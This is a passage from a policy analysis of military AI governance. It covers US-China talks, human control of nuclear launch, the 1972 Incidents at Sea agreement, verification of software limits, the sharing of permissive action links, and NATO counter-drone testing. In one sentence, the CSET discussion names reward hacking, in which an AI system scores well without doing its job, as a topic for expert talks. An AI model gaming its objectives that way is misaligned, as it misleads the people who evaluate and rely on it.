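Members of an unofficial US-China dialogue later produced a more detailed list. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since October 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: a fault or decision that starts it, the machine's action, the harm, and the other side's response. Limits can make the first phase less likely or keep the last from growing into a war. In a reply published with the paper, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposed steps including notice of exercises with drone swarms and human approval for any use of weapons in routine encounters.

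### How the main proposals fare

Human control of nuclear launch benefits both sides, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. A breach would probably go unnoticed until it was too late. But Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little harm to an honest state, because most states would sign a pledge only if it already matched their practice. For the same reason, the pledge is worth little in a negotiation. The United States, Britain and France had committed to human control in 2022, and The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argues that negotiating to exclude AI from nuclear command therefore never appealed to China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless endorsed the principle of human control in November 2024.

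The US and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches doesn't cover the advice behind the decision, so a president could keep the promise and still act on a false warning from an AI system. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Automatic retaliation also has a strategic logic, because leaders who are certain that their forces will strike back can wait when a warning is ambiguous. This was part of the reasoning behind Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system.

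Rules for encounters between autonomous craft do best on the test. Both sides want to avoid an accidental battle, and outsiders can watch what a drone does even though they can't read its code. But how easily a rule can be checked depends heavily on its wording. Kahl's proposal would be hard to check because nobody outside can tell whether a person approved a drone's shot. The other side can see distance, speed and who fired first much more easily.

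A rule against firing first is safe only if each side's software can reliably tell when it is under attack. Suppose drones from two states meet 1,000 times a year, and each drone's software falsely detects an attack once in 10,000 meetings. The chance of at least one unprovoked shot is then 18 percent a year. If the error rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 86 percent. Two states that adopt this rule therefore each have a reason to care how well the other tests its drones.

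Marking is much weaker because paint and radio signals are very easy to fake. Even marks made in good faith could mislead, since many craft switch between modes and some operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own systems are. Closed areas are easier to monitor if a craft is visibly uncrewed. But the places where an accident is most likely to escalate are often claimed by both states, and neither wants to seem to give up its claim.

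A state that gives notice of its exercises gives up only a little secrecy, and satellites would probably reveal a large drone exercise that it had failed to announce. The value of an incident channel is harder to judge. If an AI system attacks a foreign network by mistake, a quick message saying so could prevent retaliation. But a state that attacked on purpose could send the same message to gain time, so the receiver needs other evidence or past experience of honest warnings to trust it. Kahl also wants agreed ways to confirm who is calling, because AI can imitate a voice.

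For test standards, Kahl suggests that rivals exchange principles and descriptions of procedures but no code. A state that tests properly loses little if its rival only pretends to, because its own weapons still improve. The greater risk, which Imbrie and Kania raised, is that the rival follows the advice and fields better weapons.

### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement achieved

The best historical precedent for rules on encounters is the agreement to prevent incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their ships and aircraft had harassed one another for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the sea.

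The agreement allowed both fleets to keep following each other but set rules for how they did it. Ships on surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy normally had to give three to five days' warning of maneuvers that endangered ships or aircraft, and naval officers from both countries met every year to go over complaints. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the agreement let captains judge how far away to stay.

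In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He spoke for only one of the two navies, and relations had also improved for other reasons in the 1970s. But by 1985 relations had been poor for years, so the earlier improvement alone doesn't explain why incidents stayed low. The agreement probably helped, though nobody can say by how much. Dangerous encounters still happened. In 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The 1988 incident took place in waters the Soviet Union claimed, during a dispute over the right of passage that the agreement had not settled.

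The United States and China have tried something similar with much less success. They set up regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to fall 2023, more than in the previous decade.

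One likely reason for the difference is that both Cold War navies faced danger, since each shadowed the other across the world's oceans. Today, American aircraft fly near China's coast far more often than Chinese aircraft fly near America's, and Beijing wants the American flights to stop. If danger discourages those flights, China may not benefit from making encounters safer. Drones could make this worse, because a state may take bigger risks when no pilot can die.

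Still, some Chinese officers have taken an interest in the precedent. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, cited the 1972 agreement when he argued for US-China confidence-building measures that would include military AI.

### Declarations by many states

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to give military AI well-defined uses, test it rigorously throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. The February text also included human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November did not. More than 50 states had joined by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

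The declaration's effect on conduct is hard to see, even in the United States, which wrote it. Hegseth's order to remove "blockers" in testing and the Pentagon's proposed cut to its testing office's budget don't plainly break the declaration, but they suggest that it hasn't restrained the Pentagon much. Britain endorsed the declaration and issued JSP 936 a year later, but it had already published its own principles for military AI in 2022, so JSP 936 may not be a result of the declaration.

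Support for the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has fallen. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed "Pathways to Action", which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not endorse it. "Pathways to Action" drew on a report by an expert commission, which had recommended that humans be responsible at every stage from design to use and that AI never be allowed to authorize a nuclear strike.

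Governments may have become less willing to sign as the texts moved closer to practice. A change of administration in Washington also explains part of the drop in signatures. The 35 signatories do not include the states whose rivalry creates most of the pressure for haste. It is also hard to name a weapons program that any government changed because of a REAIM text.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons include the major powers, but they work by consensus, so one objector can block a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and have gone on for more than a decade. Delegates from 128 states opened a new round in Geneva in March 2026 to work on a draft text of possible bans and rules. Their mandate ran until September, and the convention's members were due to decide in November what to do with the draft. In 2023, a Russian diplomat told a UN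 debate that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

Kritski and Almeida (2026) report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" in mid-2026. They observe that no global control on autonomous weapons exists yet, and that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the two powers to pursue pragmatic talks while global rules stalled.

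Britain has since proposed another agreement, the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026, that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The compact has no text yet, and the plan concerns AI in general more than weapons. Disclosure of incidents would be the most useful part for military rivals, if governments did not exempt their armed forces.

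### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, focusing on military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. The statement on human control that Biden and Xi made that November contained a single principle and no way to check compliance.

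Under Donald Trump, the subject moved into economic diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Xi visited Washington later that month, and China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results. The text lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

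The American text uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for the same dialogue and channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and that neither would restrain either country's AI development. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. By that standard, the important details were still missing in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but officials had not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

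Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

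Bessent's sentence would change little even if both governments wrote it down. People already take part in any major operation, and an officer who approved a list of targets the day before would count as "involved". The word "major" also leaves out a clash between two drones over a reef, where an accident seems more likely.

The US and Chinese militaries have their own talks, which get less attention. Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. According to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defense ministry spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).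 Neither account mentions AI. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that work on the promised memorandum was slow because of disagreements inside the US administration.

The unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has gone further than either government. In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and health care networks and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

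Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same term for different levels of autonomy. As of October 2025, the two sides had not even finished an agreed glossary, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. Such unofficial talks can still let experts try out wording that officials may later borrow.

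### Checking a limit on software

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but software is much harder to check. Kahl writes in his reply to Sisson that software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may be on both civilian and military networks, and that a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. A thorough inspection could also expose secrets, the obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman identified.

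The most practical limits apply to behavior that rivals can see. If a rival's drones break a distance rule in 5 percent of encounters, a navy that observes 59 encounters has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach. If they break it in 1 percent, the navy needs to observe 299 for the same chance. Testers use the same arithmetic to find unreliable systems, so frequent encounters give each side some evidence about the other's software. But this evidence comes only from peacetime, and a state can load different software before a war.

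Where behavior reveals too little, a state may be able to prove afterward what its machine did. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep a sealed record of each use of a remotely operated weapon and deposit a cryptographic hash of it with an outside body. A hash is a short code computed from the record. It doesn't reveal the contents, but an altered record would produce a different code. After a disputed attack, the state could open that one record to show that a person had given the order, and the outside body could confirm that nobody had edited it since. The method can't show that the record was true when it was sealed, or that a person who clicked "approve" had time to think. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who also replied to Sisson, warns that in many systems the human role is only formal approval.

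Some limits, such as human control of nuclear launch, don't need verification, because a state that wants them for its own reasons will keep them anyway. Limits on something militarily valuable, such as the number of autonomous drones or how fast they may attack in wartime, do need it, because a state that kept them alone could lose a war. Until inspection improves, workable limits will mostly cover peacetime encounters, nuclear launch and the exchange of information.

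### Do declarations and meetings matter?

Skeptics argue that a government earns credit for signing a declaration but nobody checks what it does next, so a careful military gets no more credit than a careless one whose government also signed. Horowitz and Scharre add that democracies are often more likely to keep the agreements they sign, so a broad code of conduct could restrain them more than their rivals. The incident channel is open to a similar criticism. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can create "a channel rather than a process" if no agency behind it can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action.

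Experience with hotlines supports the skeptics. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Governments might have only minutes to respond to a cyber incident between automated systems.

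The usual answer is that regular contact matters more than the text. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military talks as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The 1972 agreement best supports this view because its yearly meetings gave naval officers a routine way to complain about a particular captain before the next encounter. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security policy center, adds that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps. However, states in those fields were not trying to make each other's equipment fail.

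Recent US-China history fits both views. China suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, so contact stopped when tension was high. The risky intercepts continued during the suspension. American officials reported far fewer intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023 and agreed to resume military talks. Contact may have helped, or Xi may simply have told his pilots to fly safely. If he did, the 2014 rules mattered less than his wish for calmer relations, but they still gave both militaries a common description of safe conduct.

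The same talks are now the easiest place to start on AI. From November 18 to 20, 2026, while the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, officers from both militaries met in Shanghai to review how the 2014 rules had worked that year and to exchange ideas for the 2027 agenda, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The two militaries could use the 2027 meeting to settle how those rules apply to uncrewed craft: how far apart the craft must stay, what they do when they lose their data link, and whom to call when one behaves unexpectedly.

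## Spreading safe practice to rivals and allies

Rules for encounters don't restrict how each side builds its equipment. A state can go further by teaching a rival how to make its weapons less prone to accidents. The state has more leverage over allies and suppliers because it can refuse to buy their systems or connect them to its own until they pass a test.

### When a safer weapon is also a better one

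Russia planned to field Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone, by 2027. An article from CSET describes a scenario in which one gets lost and enters another country's waters. Other countries would be safer if a lost Poseidon reliably shut itself down. Better navigation would make the drones less likely to get lost, but also more likely to reach their targets in a war.

Imbrie and Kania described this dilemma in 2019. They left open how much each country cares about safety when it decides what to field. That matters a lot because, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, help is most likely to backfire if the risk of accidents was holding the military back.

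RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares such help to "seatbelts and brakes" that let a driver go faster. Suppose a rival flies 1,000 drone patrols a year near another state's ships, and one patrol in 1,000 ends in an accident. A shared technique that halves the accident rate would cut the average from one accident a year to 0.5. But if the rival now trusts its drones enough to fly 3,000 patrols, the average rises to 1.5. Halving the rate no longer reduces total accidents once patrols double, though a 90 percent cut would reduce them until patrols increased tenfold. Gan's AI companies similarly offset part of their safety gains by speeding up.

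### How permissive action links work

American officials faced the same choice over permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft under light American guard. A thief, an ally or a rogue officer might have been able to use one. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons.

A permissive action link blocks the circuit that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code. Headquarters sends the code to the soldiers who hold the weapon only with an order to fire. An early four-digit code had 10,000 combinations, so someone trying one every ten seconds could get through them all in 28 hours. Later locks used codes of up to twelve digits and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The lock prevents unauthorized use, but it can't stop a leader from ordering a launch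 in response to a false warning.

The United States shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental launch, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warhead. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, even described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

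### Ding's comparison of nuclear rivals

The United States did not do the same for every nuclear state. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain why in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He compares American decisions about four countries.

| Country | What it needed | Contact between specialists | What the United States did |
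|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Occasional scientific meetings | Shared the idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Better protection for warheads and nuclear material | Frequent visits between weapons laboratories | Gave extensive help |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks and related safety technology | Laboratory visits that ended after a few years | Withheld the locks |
| Pakistan, from the late 1990s | Modern locks and better security | Very little | Withheld the locks but gave other help |

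Ding's explanation is that countries can share a simple technology by describing the idea, but sharing a complex one requires specialists to work together. A modern lock is built into the warhead, so an engineer who helps to install one may need to know how the rival's warhead works, and may reveal how American ones work. Much of the skill is also tacit, so experts can't fully write it down. Specialists who have worked together for years learn what they can discuss without giving away secrets. Without that experience, officials on both sides tend to refuse to cooperate.

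Shared interest alone did not sustain nuclear cooperation between the United States and China. Siegfried Hecker ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for much of the time the two countries cooperated. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety and was "eager to learn", while the United States was eager to resume contacts that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratories' cooperation collapsed.

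David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had kept the locks from China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration had the same fear about Pakistan. It spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal after 2001 but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials suspected American parts might contain a secret "kill switch". RAND adds that American officials worried that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

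These cases make it plausible that building contacts early helps, but they don't prove it. All four involve the same donor, and relations between the governments changed along with contact between the scientists. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer seemed a serious threat, which might explain the American help even without the laboratory visits. No one knows whether a lock based on the American idea ever prevented a launch, or whether Soviet engineers would have developed one anyway.

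Contacts can also weaken. The United States and China opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since "derailed" official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026. Military AI specialists have much less history to draw on, since official US-China talks on AI began only in 2024. Military AI is also more like the modern lock than the early one, because showing that a neural network is reliable may require access to its training data, its test results and the model itself.

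### Which AI techniques give the least away

RAND sorts safety techniques by what else a rival could do with them.

| Technique | How it improves safety | What else a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly | Teaches the model to follow its developers' values | A way to train in any other values, such as party ideology |
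| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Warn developers what a model could do | Exercises for training those abilities into a model |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | May provide evidence that a model is safe for its intended use | Ideas for more efficient models |
| Risk management rules, danger thresholds and incident reporting | Help an organization notice and handle problems | Little technical knowledge, but perhaps the confidence to deploy more |

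RAND concludes that the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China and instead talk with it about the subjects in the last row. It also thinks American officials could learn something in return, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

One objection to secrecy is that Chinese researchers will soon discover the same techniques themselves. RAND accepts much of this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the frontier, so secrecy would probably delay Chinese researchers by months rather than years. That delay may justify withholding a method that makes models much more capable, but it is a weak reason to withhold one that mainly prevents accidents.

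Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to share technical work. They ask whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge cooperation easiest in two areas. One is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used to train it. The other is writing down common procedures, which mostly records what both sides already know.

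A rival that helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors might also learn more than they were supposed to. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory, dealt with this by limiting aircraft to certified sensors with an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could similarly use a device that reveals only the answer to one agreed question.

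Joint testing is riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. For example, testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. Tests for false or biased answers would expose less than tests for hacking ability.

Neither analysis is mainly about weapons. For weapons, a government could ask whether a technique prevents actions that nobody wants or helps the weapon do what its owner wants. Shutting down a lost drone mostly prevents unwanted actions. Resistance to jamming and decoys helps the owner, and a military that plans to jam its rival's drones has no reason to teach the rival how to resist. So of the three qualities, security is often the hardest to spread to an adversary. An exception is protection against third parties, because neither Washington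 nor Beijing would want terrorists to take control of the other's drone swarm.

CSET proposes working up to such exchanges in stages. Experts would first agree on definitions and then work on standards for testing autonomous vehicles. Unofficial talks could take up problems such as reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its job. If that went well, governments could explore sharing fail-safe mechanisms. CSET also noted that no single US office seemed to track all the dialogues, so officials could easily miss an agreement experts had already reached.

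### Making tests the price of access

Allies present a different problem because their systems have to work together. When an American battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, an American failure killed an ally's crew. Digital links add another danger, because an enemy who breaches one system could feed false data to the rest. If ten allied systems share a network and each has a 5 percent chance of being breached during a war, the chance of at least one breach is about 40 percent. Each ally therefore has a selfish reason to care how well the others protect their AI.

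An alliance can act on that interest by refusing to buy or connect untested systems. This is Vogel's California effect, with a group of defense ministries as the large market. Suppose a test costs a supplier $3 million, and the supplier earns $10,000 on each counter-drone system it sells. One country's order for 100 systems would earn $1 million, too little to cover the test. If ten countries each order 100 systems and accept the same test, the supplier earns $10 million and has $7 million left after paying for the test. If each country insists on its own test, the supplier would spend $30 million to earn the same $10 million, so a common test matters as much as a strict one.

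Civil aviation shows that this kind of pressure can reach a rival. China's regulator certified the C919 airliner in 2022, but the manufacturer also wants European approval so it can sell there. In 2025 the head of the European Union's aviation safety agency said approval would take another three to six years. The manufacturer has to produce evidence that satisfies foreign engineers, even though it already has customers at home. But China doesn't sell combat drones to NATO members, so a NATO test could influence Chinese weapons makers in this way only if countries that buy from both sides began to ask for similar evidence.

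In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, November 2025), Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS argue for American leadership. They want Washington to share AI models and testing methods with allies, help them protect their AI from hacking and manipulation, write common technical standards, and relax rules that prevent technology sharing even with close partners. They also suggest using the 2023 political declaration to share information with countries outside the alliances on how to make sure AI weapons perform as designed. They argue that accidents could turn the public against military AI and slow its adoption, so even its enthusiasts have a reason to test it.

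Their plan depends on the United States having a standard worth copying. Two months after the article appeared, Hegseth made speed of deployment a main criterion for the Pentagon's purchases. Allies who want to connect to American systems may copy that priority too. Interoperability also doesn't guarantee reliability, because two systems can exchange data perfectly while one sends the other false targets.

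### NATO's standard and its marketplace

NATO began with a general standard for responsible AI. It created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn six principles, including reliability, into something project teams could use. The board's founding document claims, as advocates of a race to the top do, that "more reliable, interoperable and safer systems" will help give NATO an advantage over its rivals. Under the same document, the board should not put unnecessary barriers in the way of adopting AI quickly.

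According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board was due to finish the standard by the end of that year. NATO does not appear to have published it. In July 2024, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed more standards and the main parts of an alliance-wide testing system among its goals. The Pentagon also helped NATO adapt an American toolkit for responsible AI, but Breaking Defense reported that the NATO version wasn't public.

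Even a finished standard would have limited force. NATO planned a process standard, which certifies how a team built its system rather than how well it works, so a supplier could follow every step and still deliver a drone that fails under jamming. Project leaders would assess themselves periodically, and member states could ignore the standard in their own programs.

In a newer project, NATO tests the equipment itself. In 2026 it began building a marketplace where members can buy systems that detect and stop drones. Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (2026) describes nine intended uses, from protecting a single site to guarding a border, with fixed, transportable and mobile versions of each type. For each use, NATO planned to offer two products, the best value for money and the cheapest that met the technical requirements. Buyers could lease a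 system for a month or two before deciding whether to buy it.

A company whose system goes through NATO's standard trials can earn an "innovation badge". UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace* quotes a NATO official calling the badge "not a certification" but an assurance from a trusted party that the system performs as stated. The badge applies only to the configuration that NATO tested, so a major change requires a new test. As of May, members were still negotiating what counts as a major change. Six countries are setting up test ranges, and observers from one range are expected to watch trials at another so that the results are comparable.

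This comes much closer to rewarding reliability, but NATO planned to sign contracts in the summer and run the standard tests in September. A badge awarded after a contract is signed can't help a supplier win that contract, though it may still help the supplier win orders from individual countries. The half of the catalog reserved for the cheapest acceptable product also gives suppliers no reason to exceed the minimum.

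Another difficulty is how quickly tactics change. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, told Defense News that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average from 2023 to 2025. NATO wants to hold a test campaign about every six weeks, so tactics could change two or three times between campaigns. The number of trials is less of an obstacle. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten takes 29 successful engagements in a row, so a campaign with 18 companies would need about 520 target drones, which is affordable when the targets are cheap.

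The marketplace could become large enough to matter, because allies promised at their July summit to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone equipment over five years. NATO (2026) said the marketplace would ensure that products were "NATO-tested". On November 5, NATO (2026) reported that it was speeding up counter-drone procurement. It does not appear to have announced which products, if any, earned the first badges planned for September.

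### Has anyone bought the better-tested system?

There seems to be no public case of a government choosing one military AI system over another because it tested better. Classified cases may exist, since ministries rarely publish how they score bids. But suppliers and governments don't advertise test results much, which suggests they expect other things to sell better.

Australia, Poland and South Korea, for example, have signed agreements to buy through the American counter-drone marketplace, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 Drone Defense Marketplace broadens allied access to counter-drone capabilities*, which also describes equipment that Poland and Romania are acquiring as "battle-tested in Ukraine". The Army's *JIATF-401 Marketplace strengthens allies' defense against drone threats* reports that it wanted to open the marketplace to 25 partner nations by the end of summer 2026. In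 June, American and allied officials signed a letter of intent to expand the marketplace, and the Army again promised systems proven on current battlefields, according to Chomsky's (2026) *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies*.

A combat record is evidence, and in one way it's better than a test because the enemy was trying to win. But buyers often hear only about the successes. A system that has shot down 200 drones could have a success rate of 80 percent if it made 250 attempts, or 20 percent if it made 1,000. The record also reflects the weather, jamming and drones of one war. A seller could make its record more useful to buyers by publishing the number of attempts and the conditions.

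Buyers sometimes discover poor reliability only after they have paid. In 2019 a Pentagon inspector general's report said that maintenance problems had left just one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones fully fit for missions. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with them. These drones were remotely piloted aircraft, not AI weapons, but both cases show that buyers notice failures. China has kept exporting the CH-4 despite some customers' disappointment.

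*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that American leadership on safety and security could make American AI products more attractive abroad and win support from allies. It cites the space race, in which the United States gained prestige partly by bringing other countries into projects such as Intelsat, the satellite communications organization. This precedent makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that countries would choose weapons for their reliability. A better test would be to publish comparable results for several counter-drone systems and see whether orders moved toward the most reliable ones. NATO could do this with its marketplace if members agreed to release the scores.

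### Britain's dependence on its partners

Britain shows how partnerships can spread AI faster than they spread testing. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two agreements that Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced within a month. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to access Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. In September, it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Britain also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

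Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, even though JSP 936 already applies to British defense projects. They warn that rapid investment without such safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. Among other examples, they cite an American strike that hit a school during the war in Iran. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people checking it missed the error. If that account is right, testing would have revealed the problem only if it had included out-of-date records and checked whether anyone noticed them.

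They also report worries in Westminster that the United States could turn off technology on which Britain depends. Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet this is the same fear of a "kill switch" that made Pakistan suspicious of American help. It gives Britain a reason to demand access to the systems it buys, though Britain has little power to insist if it can't easily buy elsewhere. With access, its own engineers could look for hidden controls and test how the systems behave without American support.

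Ukraine may have more leverage because its combat data are scarce and valuable. It could offer them only to partners that report how their systems perform. Under the agreement that Cole and Wilkinson describe, Britain provides research and development in return for the data, not performance reports. British systems trained on these data will also need trials in other conditions, because a model trained on drones over the Donbas may do badly over the North Atlantic.

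### Rival blocs and rival standards

An alliance that sets standards to gain an advantage over China gives China a reason to reject them. The Pentagon official in charge of responsible AI under Joe Biden presented the American toolkit partly as a way to promote American values and contrast them with China's approach, according to Breaking Defense. That may win over allies, but it makes the same methods harder for Chinese officials to adopt openly. China also has ambitions of its own and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

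Governments also use standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite a world trade agreement that requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. In practice, they say, this has let Chinese actors largely push through some international telecommunications standards and then impose them on foreign companies in China. They consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. A NATO test could have the same fault if members wrote it to suit their own manufacturers' products.

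Threatening to exclude a country from a joint program doesn't always make it comply. Turkey helped build the F-35 and planned to buy about 100, but it also bought Russia's S-400 air defense system. The United States feared that the S-400 would help Russia learn to detect the F-35, so it removed Turkey from the program in 2019. The exclusion protected the aircraft's secrets, but Turkey kept the Russian system.

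Even with two sets of standards, each bloc would have safer weapons if its own tests were demanding. But each might lower its requirements to win customers in countries outside both blocs, as Cary accused Delaware of doing with company law. Common test methods would make lower requirements harder to hide. NATO is already adapting a civilian European standard for its counter-drone trials, according to UK Defence Journal, and it could publish the general method while keeping the exact scenarios secret. A country such as Saudi Arabia, which has bought drones from China and other weapons from the United States, could then put both countries' products through the same trial before choosing between them.

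## Judging whether the competition has changed

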